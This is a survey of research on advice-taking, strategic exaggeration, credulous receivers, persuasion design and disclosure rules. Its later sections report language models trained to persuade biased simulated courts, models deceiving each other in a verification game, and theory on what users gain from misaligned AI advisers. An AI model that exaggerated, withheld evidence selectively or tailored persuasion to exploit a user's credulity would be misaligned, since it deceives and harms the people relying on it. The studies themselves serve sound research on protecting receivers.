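Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. People gave the advice an average weight of 32% when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. When two independent estimates are equally good, the best weight is 50%, because averaging cancels some of their errors.

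Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) explained this reluctance as egocentric discounting, in which people give their own opinion more weight than other people's. They may do this because they know the reasons behind their own estimate but not the adviser's, or because they fear bad advice more than they value good advice.

Underweighting advice adds little error when the adviser is no better than the participant. If each has a mean squared error of 100, giving the advice a weight of 50% reduces the participant's error to 50, and a weight of 37% reduces it to about 53. Underweighting adds more error when the adviser is an expert. If the expert's mean squared error is 50, the best weight is two-thirds, which reduces the participant's error to 33, while a weight of 48% reduces it to 39.

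### Why people can be stubborn and credulous at once

People can give advice too little weight and still be credulous, because these are different errors. In the formula for the manager's score, the weight on the signal and the uncorrected share are separate factors. Advice experiments measure the weight, usually with advisers who have no reason to mislead. These experiments don't show whether people would subtract an adviser's bias if he had one.

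Suppose a buyer thinks a car is worth $4,500. The seller's friend thinks it is worth $5,500 but tells the buyer $6,500. If she moves 37% of the way towards his figure, she ends up at $5,240. If he had given his real opinion, the same 37% shift would have taken her to $4,870. She has ignored most of his advice, yet his exaggeration has raised her estimate by $370. Her uncorrected share is 100%, because she discounted his figure only as much as she would have discounted an honest one.

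Still, stubbornness limits the damage, and it can even improve the receiver's decisions. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) models a receiver who moves only part of the way from her initial belief to the one Bayes' rule gives. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge initially puts the chance of guilt at 30% and convicts at 50%. If she moves only 70% of the way, the prosecutor has to design a test whose flags mean at least a 59% chance of guilt. Per 100 defendants, he can then flag only about 21 innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones, so the judge makes about 21 mistakes instead of 30.

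A prosecutor who doesn't know how stubborn a judge is can learn this from her verdicts. Pan and colleagues show that he should start with strong evidence and gradually weaken it, because he loses only a few convictions if the evidence is slightly stronger than necessary but all of them if it is too weak.

### What predicts too much trust

People are easier to mislead when they know little about the subject. Bailey and colleagues cite evidence that people take more advice when they know less or find a decision difficult. This is sensible if the adviser is honest, but it also gives more weight to any exaggeration. People who know little are also less able to notice implausible claims. Levine argues that people detect lies much better outside the laboratory, where they can draw on what they know, consider motives and check facts.

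In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when people discussed reasoning questions with an adviser. True answers were more persuasive than false ones only when participants were already confident in their own answer.

People can also fail to discount advisers with a poor record when they get no feedback. When Jones and colleagues' participants learned the right answer after each conversation, AI advisers with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, against 21% for those with a record of being wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not significant.

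People can sometimes judge advisers without feedback. Jones and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which participants did so, for instance when the adviser was much less accurate than they were. But people need to know enough to recognise bad advice. Their judgments are also unreliable when they tend to make the same mistakes as the adviser, because agreement is then weak evidence of accuracy. *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* (2021) reports predictable distortions in trust under these conditions.

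People also trust too much when nothing draws their attention to the sender's motives. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, participants judged three statements about sexual harassment. Most of those who received no background information believed all three. Information suggesting a motive to lie reduced belief, except when the statement scored highly on the features psychologists use to assess testimony, such as detail. A detailed account may deserve more belief, but a skilled liar could also use detail to overcome suspicion about his motives.

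Even knowing the motive and getting regular feedback doesn't guarantee a full correction, as Cai and Wang's receivers showed.

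## What happens when some receivers believe what they are told

A sender who knows that some of his audience will believe him can tailor his claims to those people, and everyone else then has to interpret what he says. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, and Kartik and colleagues added such people to Crawford and Sobel's model. A share α of the receivers are credulous and act on any number they hear, while the rest are rational. The sender still wants an action b above the truth, and lying still carries no penalty. For now, x can be any number, however large.

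### How much the sender exaggerates

Suppose a stock analyst cares only about the market's average response to his message, m. If the rational investors manage to work out x, the average response is

(1 − α)x + αm

He wants this to equal x + b, which happens when

m = x + b/α

The rational investors know α and b, so they subtract b/α from the analyst's report and recover x exactly. The credulous investors' estimates are b/α too high. The analyst gets the average response he wanted, so he has no reason to change his report.

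The same formula holds when there is only one receiver, who is credulous with probability α, but for a different reason. If she is rational, she chooses x, which is lower than the sender wants by b. If she is credulous, she chooses x + b/α, which is higher than he wants by b/α − b. A slightly larger claim would improve the first outcome and worsen the second. With squared losses, the gain is proportional to (1 − α) × b and the loss to α × (b/α − b). These are equal, so he has no reason to change his claim.

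In both versions, the average error across receivers is α × b/α, or b, whatever α is. The mean squared error is α × (b/α)², or b²/α. With a bias of 1:

| Credulous share α | Exaggeration | Error of a credulous receiver | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

So when credulous people become rarer, the average error doesn't fall. It is concentrated on fewer people, who are each more badly misled.

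The analyst exaggerates more to a sceptical market because he can raise the average estimate only through the investors who believe him. To raise it by 1, he has to make each believer's estimate 2 too high if half the investors believe him, and 10 too high if only a tenth do. With a single receiver, the chance that she is credulous restrains the sender, because he doesn't want her to act on an absurdly high number. The smaller that chance, the more he exaggerates before it deters him.

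The exaggeration can also be calculated step by step. In ordinary cheap talk, the rounds of exaggerating and discounting never end, but credulous receivers make each round smaller than the last. If half of the audience is credulous and b is 1, the sender first adds 1. The rational half then subtract 1, which lowers the average response by only 0.5, so the sender adds another 0.5. The next steps are 0.25 and 0.125, and the total approaches 2. If a tenth are credulous, the steps are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and the total approaches 10.

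Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, found a similar pattern in a model where every receiver is rational but lying has a cost. As that cost shrinks towards zero, the sender's reports come to reveal everything he knows, but his exaggeration grows without limit. They think a sender in this position would probably refuse to communicate if he could.

Large exaggerations therefore don't show that an audience is gullible, and may not even show that anyone in it is. Kartik and colleagues point out that it is enough for the sender to believe that a receiver might be credulous. If he wrongly thinks that a tenth of receivers are credulous, he reports x + 10, and rational receivers who know what he thinks subtract 10.

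### A sender who simply adds his bias

Some senders may not adapt to their audience. Suppose the sender always reports x + b, as most of the language models tested by Hasani Balyani and colleagues did, and the rational receivers know it. Only the credulous receivers are then wrong, overestimating x by b, so the average error is αb and the mean squared error is αb². Each cell below gives the average error followed by the mean squared error, again with a bias of 1.

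| Credulous share α | Sender adds b | Sender optimises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 1 / 10 |

The two senders have the same incentive, but with a credulous share of 0.1 the optimising sender causes ten times the average error and a hundred times the mean squared error. The simple sender is the optimising sender stopped after one step of reasoning. After three steps he would add 2.71, still far from 10. Most people in Cai and Wang's experiment thought no more than two steps ahead, so the full b/α is a better guide to senders who can calculate it, or who can try many messages and keep what works, than to people like these.

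Optimising helps a sender who wants to move a market's average response, but hurts one who faces a single receiver. Suppose a tenth of investors are credulous and an analyst wants to raise the market's average response by 1. If he adds only 1 to his report, the average rises by 0.1 and his squared loss is 0.81. If he optimises by adding 10, he removes that loss, but the investors' mean squared error rises by 9.9. With a single receiver, the sender's expected loss in equilibrium is b²(1/α − 1), where b is the increase he wants and α is the probability that the receiver is credulous. For the same values, that loss is 9, compared with 0.9 if he could commit to adding only 1. Without that commitment, he can't gain by switching to 1, because a rational receiver would still subtract 10.

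### When the scale has a ceiling

Many real scales have a top. If ratings stop at 100, a sender who sees 95 cannot report 105. Ottaviani and Squintani solved this case for a state that is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. They assume that a credulous receiver who heard 105 would treat it as 100. (If she believed it, the earlier results would return.)

In their equilibrium, the sender still reports x + b/α when x is low, and rational receivers still recover x exactly. When x is near the top, he sends one of a few messages close to 100, each covering an interval of values. With a bias of 1, their formula implies that he reveals x exactly up to about 97.6 if half the receivers are credulous, but only up to about 89.7 if a tenth are. In the second case, when x is higher than that, rational receivers learn only whether it is between 89.7 and 92.8 or between 92.8 and 100.

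The ceiling makes little difference to the average error in these examples, which is just under 1 in both, but it matters much more on a short scale. Cai and Wang's numbers ran from 1 to 9. With a bias of 4 and 29% of the exaggeration uncorrected, senders would exaggerate by b/α, or about 14, if the scale allowed it. They actually exaggerated by 2.2 on average, and receivers' average error was 0.6, well below the bias of 4.

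Ottaviani and Squintani consider their model broadly consistent with that experiment because it predicts both inflated claims and overcommunication. But the equilibrium with a revealing range requires b/α to fit within the scale, so the data support the model's general pattern but not its formula.

### Why educating receivers can backfire

Teaching people about a sender's motives turns some credulous receivers into rational ones. In this model, the sender then exaggerates more, so if reports have a ceiling, he reaches it at a lower true value. The table shows the consequences on a scale from 0 to 100 with a bias of 1. The bottom row uses the most informative cheap talk equilibrium, and the last three columns give mean squared errors.

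| Credulous share α | Values revealed exactly | Rational receivers | Credulous receivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 97.6 | 0.01 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 89.7 | 0.33 | 93 | 9.6 |
| 0 | None | 33 | – | 33 |

When the share of credulous receivers drops from 0.5 to 0.1, a person who learns to see through the sender cuts her error from 4.0 to 0.33. But those who remain credulous are misled much more, and those who were already rational get less information. If nobody is credulous, the systematic error disappears, but so does most of the detail. Each person therefore has an interest in becoming less credulous, even though the group ends up knowing less.

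Partly educating credulous receivers may achieve nothing. If they learn to subtract 3 points from every claim, the sender reports x + b/α + 3 and their beliefs stay the same. More generally, Kartik and colleagues show that a sender who cares about the average response can overcome any fixed rule for discounting claims, provided that higher claims always raise people's estimates and the scale has no upper limit.

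Reducing the sender's bias has no such side effect. If a tenth of receivers are credulous and b falls from 1 to 0.5, the exaggeration falls from 10 to 5 and the credulous receivers' mean squared error falls from 93 to about 24. The sender also reveals values up to 94.8 instead of 89.7. Ottaviani and Squintani therefore suggest cutting the ties between experts and the groups that sponsor them.

When some investors are credulous, a bank may not voluntarily separate its analysts from its investment bankers. In ordinary cheap talk, bias hurts the sender too, so the bank would want the separation. But an analyst who can steer the average response through credulous investors gets what he wants however biased he is. Kartik and colleagues see this as a possible reason to make the separation compulsory, which would protect credulous investors without harming sophisticated ones, who can decode the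 reports either way.

The education result holds only if senders respond to the change in the credulous share. If a sender always adds b, cutting that share from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces both measures of error by 80%. The result also requires rational receivers to know the credulous share. A rational receiver who thought it was 0.2 when it was 0.1 would subtract 5 instead of 10 and be as wrong as a credulous receiver facing a sender half as biased. Other equilibria also exist. Ottaviani and Squintani show that the interval messages of ordinary cheap talk can survive if few enough receivers are credulous, but only if rational receivers interpret unexpected messages in a rather implausible way.

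### Three accounts of credulity

The credulous receivers discussed so far believe claims literally. Partial neglect and limited levels of reasoning are rival explanations of people's errors, and they predict the same behavior in some situations but not in others.

Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2025), in *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, extended Eyster and Rabin's model of neglect to games with several stages. Lin and Tan (2025), in *Cursed Job Market Signaling*, give the resulting formula for a receiver who hears a message:

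belief = χ × initial belief + (1 − χ) × belief from Bayes' rule

Such a receiver always adjusts her beliefs in the right direction after hearing a claim, but by too little, whereas a literal believer adjusts them too much.

The table shows each account applied to two earlier examples. In the first, half the owners of faulty cars say their cars are sound. In the second, the five-number game, senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent. Silence contains no claim for the literal believer to accept, so she is assumed to keep her initial estimate.

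| Account | Value of a car called "sound" | Guess after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | $5,000 | 1.5 |
| Literal belief | $6,000 | 3 |
| Partial neglect, χ = 0.4 | $4,800 | 2.1 |
| Limited reasoning, level 0 | $6,000 | 3 |
| Limited reasoning, level 1 | $4,500 | 1.5 |

The level-1 buyer expects every owner of a faulty car to lie, so she ignores what sellers say. When a sender stays silent, the level-1 receiver expects the hidden number to be a 1 or a 2, which is correct in this example. A level-2 receiver would expect senders to hide only a 1 and would guess 1, which is too low. Limited reasoning can therefore make receivers too suspicious or too trusting, depending on whether they are a step ahead of the sender or a step behind.

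A sender of cheap talk can't raise the neglectful buyer's average belief. She undervalues a "sound" car by $200, but she values a car with an admitted fault at $3,600, which is $600 too much. Sellers say "sound" three times as often as they admit a fault, so her errors average zero. But a sender who can stay silent shows her the good numbers, which she reads correctly, and hides only bad ones, so her errors all go in the same direction.

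Neither account fits all the evidence on claims. In Cai and Wang's experiment, the numbers averaged 5 and the best reply to a message of 9 was 6.0. Neglect predicts a choice between the two, but receivers chose 6.6. The small investors who took "buy" ratings literally also overreacted, which neglect can't explain. However, Hsieh and Wang's receivers in Taiwan chose 3.4 after the highest claim, between the average of 3 and the best reply of 4, as neglect predicts.

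When a sender stays silent, all three accounts can produce guesses that are too high on average, so the average doesn't distinguish them. The individual data help more, because Jin and colleagues' receivers looked more like a mixture of types than a population in which everyone neglects 40% of what silence means. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* suggests that people may more easily notice a sender's choice to withhold when he has several facts to report, because they will usually see him disclose some of them.

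The accounts also have different implications for senders. Lin and Tan consider workers who take a degree only to show employers that they are able. Suppose half of workers are able and χ is 0.4. An employer then thinks a graduate is 80% likely to be able and a non-graduate 20% likely, when the correct figures are 100% and 0%. A less able worker would therefore gain only 60% as much from a degree as he would if employers judged correctly, so a shorter degree is enough to deter him. Employers still learn something from the degree, and workers waste less effort on it. If neglect is complete, nobody gets a degree and employers learn nothing.

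### Designing evidence for people who misjudge it

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor designed his test for a judge who used Bayes' rule. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, De Clippel and Zhang (2022) extended the method to receivers who make any of a large class of updating mistakes, and studied when persuasion helps the sender and when it harms the receiver. Their results don't support the claim that worse reasoners are always easier to exploit. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of one result, no two updating rules in a broad class can be ranked across all persuasion problems.

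A mistake sometimes protects the person who makes it. In *Changing Simplistic Worldviews*, Senkov and Kerman (2024) describe a company that wants to build a factory only if it will be profitable and a consultant who wants it built only if it will be sustainable. Of such projects, 40% are profitable, 65% are sustainable and 30% are both. A naive company treats the two qualities as unrelated, so it thinks only 26% are both and is harder to convince that a recommendation to build signals profit. The consultant responds by recommending 93% of the profitable but unsustainable projects, instead of the 50% she would recommend to a company that knew the true overlap. As a result, the company makes the right decision 64.3% of the time instead of 60%, and the consultant gets her way 90.7% of the time instead of 95%. With other starting probabilities, the same mistake would hurt the company.

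Receivers' mistakes can also give the sender new tactics. Releasing information in stages never helps him against a rational receiver, but Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that it often helps against receivers who update their beliefs in other ways. He may not need to control the facts, either. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, analyse persuaders who offer an interpretation of data the audience already has, such as an investment's past returns.

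### Senders who learn how their receivers err

The sender has to know about a mistake to exploit it. Pan and colleagues asked how quickly he could learn about a mistake by watching the receiver's actions. Their receiver follows the formula for partial neglect, with a χ that the sender doesn't know. One of their examples is an online marketplace that sends fraud warnings to merchants, some of whom react strongly while others barely change their minds.

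The judge who moves only 70% of the way to the correct belief would never convict if the prosecutor assumed she was rational, because his test would be too weak to convince her. If he knew her exact χ, he would get about 21 more convictions per 100 defendants than by revealing the truth, and all the additional convictions would be of innocent people.

The sender loses little while learning χ. Pan and colleagues' cautious method weakens the evidence in small steps until it fails to persuade, then repeats this with much smaller steps. Over T rounds, its total loss compared with knowing χ from the start grows in proportion to log log T, and they prove that no method can do better. An obvious alternative, repeatedly halving the range of possible values and testing the middle, often uses evidence that is too weak, and its loss grows with log T. Going from a million rounds to a trillion doubles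 log T but raises log log T only from about 2.6 to 3.3.

They also prove that the receiver ends up no worse off than if she had received no information. This is a weak guarantee, since she could have done much better with an honest sender. The sender's speed of learning also depends on favourable conditions: he faces the same receiver, or the same type of receiver, throughout, her χ never changes, he sees each decision, and he commits to each test in advance. If he also has to learn her initial belief, his loss must grow at least as fast as log T.

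A sender can also study his audience without looking for errors in their reasoning. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026), the receiver reasons soundly, and the sender has to learn what evidence she already has from other sources.

Cheng and colleagues tested a more realistic version with language models. They trained small models to present evidence as prosecutors, using criminal trials from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Some models were trained on simulated courts that used Bayes' rule. Others were trained on a mixture that included courts with various biases, and these shifted beliefs by 2.5–12% more. The advantage remained when the court was GPT-5-mini, which was not built to follow any of the simulated courts' rules. The more persuasive models stressed causal links, anticipated counterarguments and used weak evidence more carefully,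 so at least some of what they learned was ordinary good advocacy.

All the courts in that test were language models, so the test doesn't show how much such training would influence people. But the researchers also found that real judges' past decisions contain some information about how they weigh evidence. They fitted a model of biased updating to the verdicts in 446 court sessions covering 56,623 cases. The stronger language models matched the historical verdicts roughly 4.7–9.1% more often when given the fitted values than when given a description of the judge's persona.

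## Whether warnings, verification and rival senders protect receivers

Regulators and designers can help protect receivers who correct too little for a sender's bias, even if the receivers' reasoning doesn't improve. They can warn receivers about the sender's motives, let them check some of the sender's claims, or let them hear from a rival who wants something different.

### Warning receivers about a conflict of interest

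In Crawford and Sobel's model, a receiver who knows the sender's bias makes no systematic error, so warning her about the bias ought to help. In practice, a warning works only if she judges how much the bias has distorted the advice and corrects for it, and if the warning doesn't make the advice worse.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with 147 students and jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They suggested a value to an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the truth and less for larger errors. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more the further the guess was above the true value, up to a limit of $5.50. Estimators in one group saw a note about this conflict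 of interest in large type under the advice, and those in another group saw no note.

Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each adviser kept the same partner throughout and had to write the warning by hand.

| Adviser's interests | Average advice | Average estimate | Estimator's pay per round |
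|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: shared | $16.48 | $14.21 | $1.64 |
| Coins: conflict hidden | $20.16 | $16.81 | $1.59 |
| Coins: conflict disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $1.25 |
| Houses: shared | $204,640 | $203,835 | $1.86 |
| Houses: conflict hidden | $236,138 | $221,209 | $1.37 |
| Houses: conflict disclosed | $255,394 | $229,605 | $0.87 |

Advisers exaggerated more when estimators knew about the conflict of interest. In the coin experiment, their advice exceeded their own private estimates by $3.32 when the conflict was hidden and by $7.10 when it was disclosed.

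The warning did make estimators more sceptical. Compared with the group in which advisers and estimators shared interests, a hidden conflict raised the advice about coins by $3.68 and the estimates by $2.60, so estimators left about 71% of the exaggeration uncorrected. A disclosed conflict raised the advice by $7.68 and the estimates by $3.93, leaving 51% uncorrected. For houses, the uncorrected share was 55% with a hidden conflict and 51% with a disclosed one. Although the share fell in both experiments, the exaggeration grew so much that disclosure still raised the estimates.

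The evidence that the warning raised estimates is weak, because the increase wasn't statistically significant in either experiment. The warning more clearly reduced estimators' earnings, by about a third in the house experiment, where the difference was significant, and by about a fifth in the coin experiment, where it was borderline.

The extra error in the coin experiment came mostly from more scattered estimates. People tended to undervalue the jars, and the exaggeration offset this, bringing the average estimate to $18.14, almost exactly the true average of $18.16. But the typical error rose from $5.14 to $6.69. The house experiment had no such offset, and estimators who had read the warning still overestimated prices by about $39,000 on average.

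Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount what they said, as the optimising sender does when fewer receivers are credulous. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which Cain and his co-authors call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later studies of both mechanisms.

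A warning may not help even when the advice can't change in response to it. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read that it was random. Both groups' answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and the warnings had no significant effect, even though the warned students knew which way to correct.

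### When disclosure helps

Other researchers have found that disclosure can make advice less biased. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three such lines of research. Koch and Schmidt found this effect when receivers got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found it when receivers could punish bad advice, and Sah found it among advisers who worked under a medical norm of putting patients first.

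Cain and Banker think the explanation is that these experiments made lying unusually easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt told advisers the true value to within a narrow range. Many gave advice outside it, and feedback then exposed them as liars. In Church and Kuang's experiment, if the receiver asked, the computer punished every adviser who had given bad advice. The advisers with the coin jars knew only a broad range, so they could exaggerate and still claim to have made an honest mistake. Real doctors and analysts are usually in that position, and many believe their own biased advice.

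Cain has a stake in this dispute because the new experiments challenged his own. His objection also concedes that disclosure may work where people can later tell that the advice was dishonest. If so, it should work for a weather forecaster or a stock tipster with a public record, but not for a surgeon whose patient never learns how the other treatment would have gone.

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide away from the adviser.

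Reputation doesn't guarantee that receivers are protected either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

### Checking some of the claims

Verification can protect a receiver who doesn't reason about the sender's motives. Suppose a car seller gains $2,000 if he lies about a fault undetected, but gains nothing and pays a fine if he is caught. If buyers check a quarter of such claims, the lie brings him $1,500 on average before fines (0.75 × $2,000), so any fine above $6,000 makes lying unprofitable. This protects even a buyer who believes everything, provided the seller can't tell her apart from the buyers who check.

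Receivers can rarely check everything, so a sender can exaggerate whatever they can't check. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, studied this with a game that resembles a job interview. The sender saw two numbers from 1 to 9, representing a candidate's two skills. The receiver had to accept or reject the candidate, and accepting was right only if the numbers added up to at least 11. The sender always wanted her to accept. He could claim anything about both numbers, but she would see the true value of only one.

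A receiver who saw neither number and learned nothing from the claims would do best to reject everyone, which would be right in 45 of the 81 possible cases, or 56%. In the equilibrium that is best for her, she accepts exactly those senders who have at least one number of 7 or more, and she is right in 66 cases, or 81%. She still makes mistakes; for example, she accepts a sender with an 8 and a 1 and rejects one with a 6 and a 5. Seeing one of the two numbers therefore removes more than half of her mistakes, even if all senders lie whenever lying helps them.

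Real receivers earned less than this. In the version where senders chose which number to reveal, they usually showed the stronger one and inflated the other. Receivers generally responded sensibly but made many random errors. When receivers chose instead, they saw the stronger number less often but earned about the same. So letting the sender pick the evidence did not measurably harm receivers here, though the sender could reveal only one of two numbers and the receiver knew this.

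The danger is greater when the sender has a lot of evidence to choose from. Suppose a seller has five independent test scores, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and shows only the best. That score averages 83, while a randomly chosen score averages 50. A buyer who verifies the score will find that it is genuine, so she also has to ask how many scores he chose from. Enke's participants often failed to ask this kind of question about unseen evidence. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested a model of such selective disclosure in the laboratory and confirmed its main qualitative predictions.

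### Language models as senders and receivers

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) combines free-form language with limited checking in a game called MixTalk. Language models played both the sender and the receiver, so the results are not direct evidence of how well people would do.

The sender knows several facts, for example about a used car, a job applicant or an insurance claim. It writes a message in which it may state some of them, distort others and leave out the rest. The receiver can check some kinds of claim with tools, but each check uses part of a limited budget. It then estimates all the facts, including those the sender left out. The sender incurs a penalty if a perfectly reliable check contradicts something it stated. Most of the interesting cases lie between cheap talk, where the receiver can check nothing, and verifiable disclosure, where it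 can check everything using little of its budget.

Mahmud and colleagues ran tournaments among five leading models. Senders invented checkable facts, exaggerated uncheckable ones or stayed silent, depending on what receivers could verify. Models that did well as senders often did poorly as receivers, and vice versa, so skill at misleading others didn't bring skill at resisting deception. Similarly, Jin and colleagues' participants hid low numbers as senders but, as receivers, failed to suspect that others were doing the same.

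One of their illustrations shows how checking can fail. A hospital's agent reports a genuine lab test and describes the patient's symptoms vividly, but omits the risk factors. The insurer's agent checks part of the claim, notices that the risk factors are missing and becomes suspicious. But it wrongly connects the omission with severe symptoms, and so assesses the claim too favourably.

Advice drawn from the tournaments made the receivers more accurate and harder to exploit in all three settings. A program picked out the episodes in which receivers had done well against each kind of sender and summarised them in a playbook for the model to read before it played. The playbook is more specific than a warning because it describes what to do about a tactic as well as the motive behind it. It is not known whether people would benefit from such a playbook, and Knapp and Stelzeneder's receivers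 benefited little from a tool that did the arithmetic for them.

### Why a rival can replace scepticism

When a sender can be vague but can't lie, a receiver can protect herself by assuming the worst. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives the example of a food label that promises "not more than 30% fat", which a sceptical shopper reads as exactly 30%. The seller therefore has good reason to state the exact figure. In this argument, which comes from a 1986 paper by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, the protection depends entirely on the shopper's scepticism.

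Milgrom and Roberts also showed that competition between senders can relieve the receiver of that burden. The five-number game illustrates why. Suppose two senders know the number. One wants the receiver to guess high, the other wants her to guess low, and each can either show the number or stay silent. The receiver reads nothing into silence, so she guesses 3 if neither shows it.

The receiver guesses 3 if neither sender shows her the number. If the number is 4 or 5, the first sender shows it because he wants her to guess higher. If it is 1 or 2, the other sender shows it because he wants her to guess lower. Only a 3 can stay hidden, and then her guess is right. The same reasoning works if she guesses 2 or 4.5 instead. Whatever she guesses, one of the senders gains by correcting any mistake, so she never makes one. With only the first sender, she would overestimate every hidden 1 and 2.

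Gentzkow and Kamenica state the condition in general terms. Whatever the truth is, at least one sender must want the receiver to know it. Several other things have to hold as well:

- The rivals both have the evidence, and neither can fake it.
- Showing it costs them little.
- They don't collude.
- The receiver sees the evidence and understands it.

The number of senders matters much less than how their interests differ. Two stock analysts who both want investors to buy will keep quiet about a bad result, and adding more analysts with the same motive doesn't help investors.

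Competition is also less reliable when senders can distort the evidence. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision maker can rely on well-informed rivals if the burden of misreporting deters them, but that it often doesn't. In the model in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026), a competitor can restrain one source while leading the other to start misreporting.

Rival senders can sometimes help receivers even when nobody can verify what they say. Suppose one adviser shares an investor's interests on whether to buy stocks or bonds, and another shares them on whether to invest at home or abroad. She can listen to each on the question where he has no reason to mislead her. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested this idea, proposed by Marco Battaglini, in games with two senders and two yes-or-no questions. Receivers generally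 identified the truth more often than with a single sender. They did best when each sender could speak about only one question, since the two then couldn't contradict each other.

### What people do when sellers compete

Sellers more often compete for customers than over whether a single fact is true. Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, ran the five-number game with 173 people in Nottingham. Each receiver met either one sender or two, depending on the version. When there were two, each had his own number, and the receiver said which sender she preferred. That sender had a 75% chance of being the one who got paid.

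| | One sender | Two senders |
|---|---|---|
| Senders disclosing a 2 | 25% | 41% |
| Senders disclosing a 3 | 71% | 85% |
| Senders disclosing a 4 | 91% | 98% |
| Average withheld number | 1.85 | 1.62 |

Receivers with two senders earned more because they encountered silence less often. They were no more sceptical of silence than with one sender. Their guesses after it were about the same, even though the withheld numbers were lower.

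In another experiment, reported in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025) had buyers bid for goods after sellers chose which facts to report. Competition again led sellers to disclose more, but buyers also became more credulous, which cancelled the benefit. Describing the market as competitive was enough to cause this. The researchers compare it to drivers taking more risks because they feel safer. In both experiments, competition changed senders more than it educated receivers. Receivers let their guard down only in the second, and this difference may depend on how prominently the competition was presented.

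Theoretical models give similar reason for caution. In *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, Ispano and Schwardmann (2016) model markets where some consumers fail to infer that a firm withholding information about quality probably sells a poor product. Neither competition nor the presence of sophisticated consumers necessarily protects them, and campaigns to educate consumers can encourage firms to exploit those who remain naive. *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms, and the Role of Consumer Protection*, which examines sellers' advice and the right to cancel a purchase, finds that consumer protection works when most buyers are credulous and backfires when most are wary, while the opposite is true of competition policy.

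### The most a user can gain from one misaligned AI

Two recent results apply these ideas to AI systems, and both begin with a user who reasons well. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much such a user can learn from one AI system whose goal differs from hers. She wants to answer as many of n yes-or-no questions correctly as she can. The AI has the answers, and its goal is to get her to say "yes" as often as possible. As in Bayesian persuasion, it commits to a rule for what to reveal, and she knows the rule.

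Let R₀ be the number of questions she would expect to get right alone. Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the AI chooses the best rule for itself, her expected score is at most

(n + R₀) / 2

The AI can therefore close at most half of the gap between her score and a perfect one. She can get at least half the questions right by choosing the more likely answer to each, so her score with the AI is at most 1.5 times her score without it.

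The proof relies on a trade-off between how often the receiver is right and how often she says "yes". Suppose there are ten questions, and the answer to each is "yes" with a probability of 30%. Alone, she says "no" every time and expects to get 7 right. If each question earns one point when she is right and one point when she says "yes", the total is at most 2 when the true answer is "yes" and at most 1 when it is "no", so the total for ten questions averages at most 13. Yachbes and Tardos show that the AI can always get at least 4.5 "yes" answers on average, which leaves at most 8.5 points for correct answers.

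She often gets less. If the answers are independent of each other, the AI can get 6 "yes" answers, and she gets 7 right, the same as she would alone. On each question she is then like Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, who gained nothing from the prosecutor's evidence. She can gain only when the answers are related, because a message that supports a false "yes" to one question may reveal the answer to another. The best example Yachbes and Tardos found has six questions and improves her score by a factor of 39/31, about 1.26. The true limit is between that and 1.5.

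The bound limits how much a rational user can gain from the AI. She also never has to score below R₀, since she can ignore the AI. A credulous user can score below R₀. If she believes an AI that answers "yes" to all ten questions, she gets 3 right instead of 7.

### When misaligned AI systems compete

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion for a user who can consult several AI systems. It is enough that some weighted average of their goals comes close to hers, even if no single system shares her goals. In mathematical terms, her goals lie in or near the convex hull of theirs.

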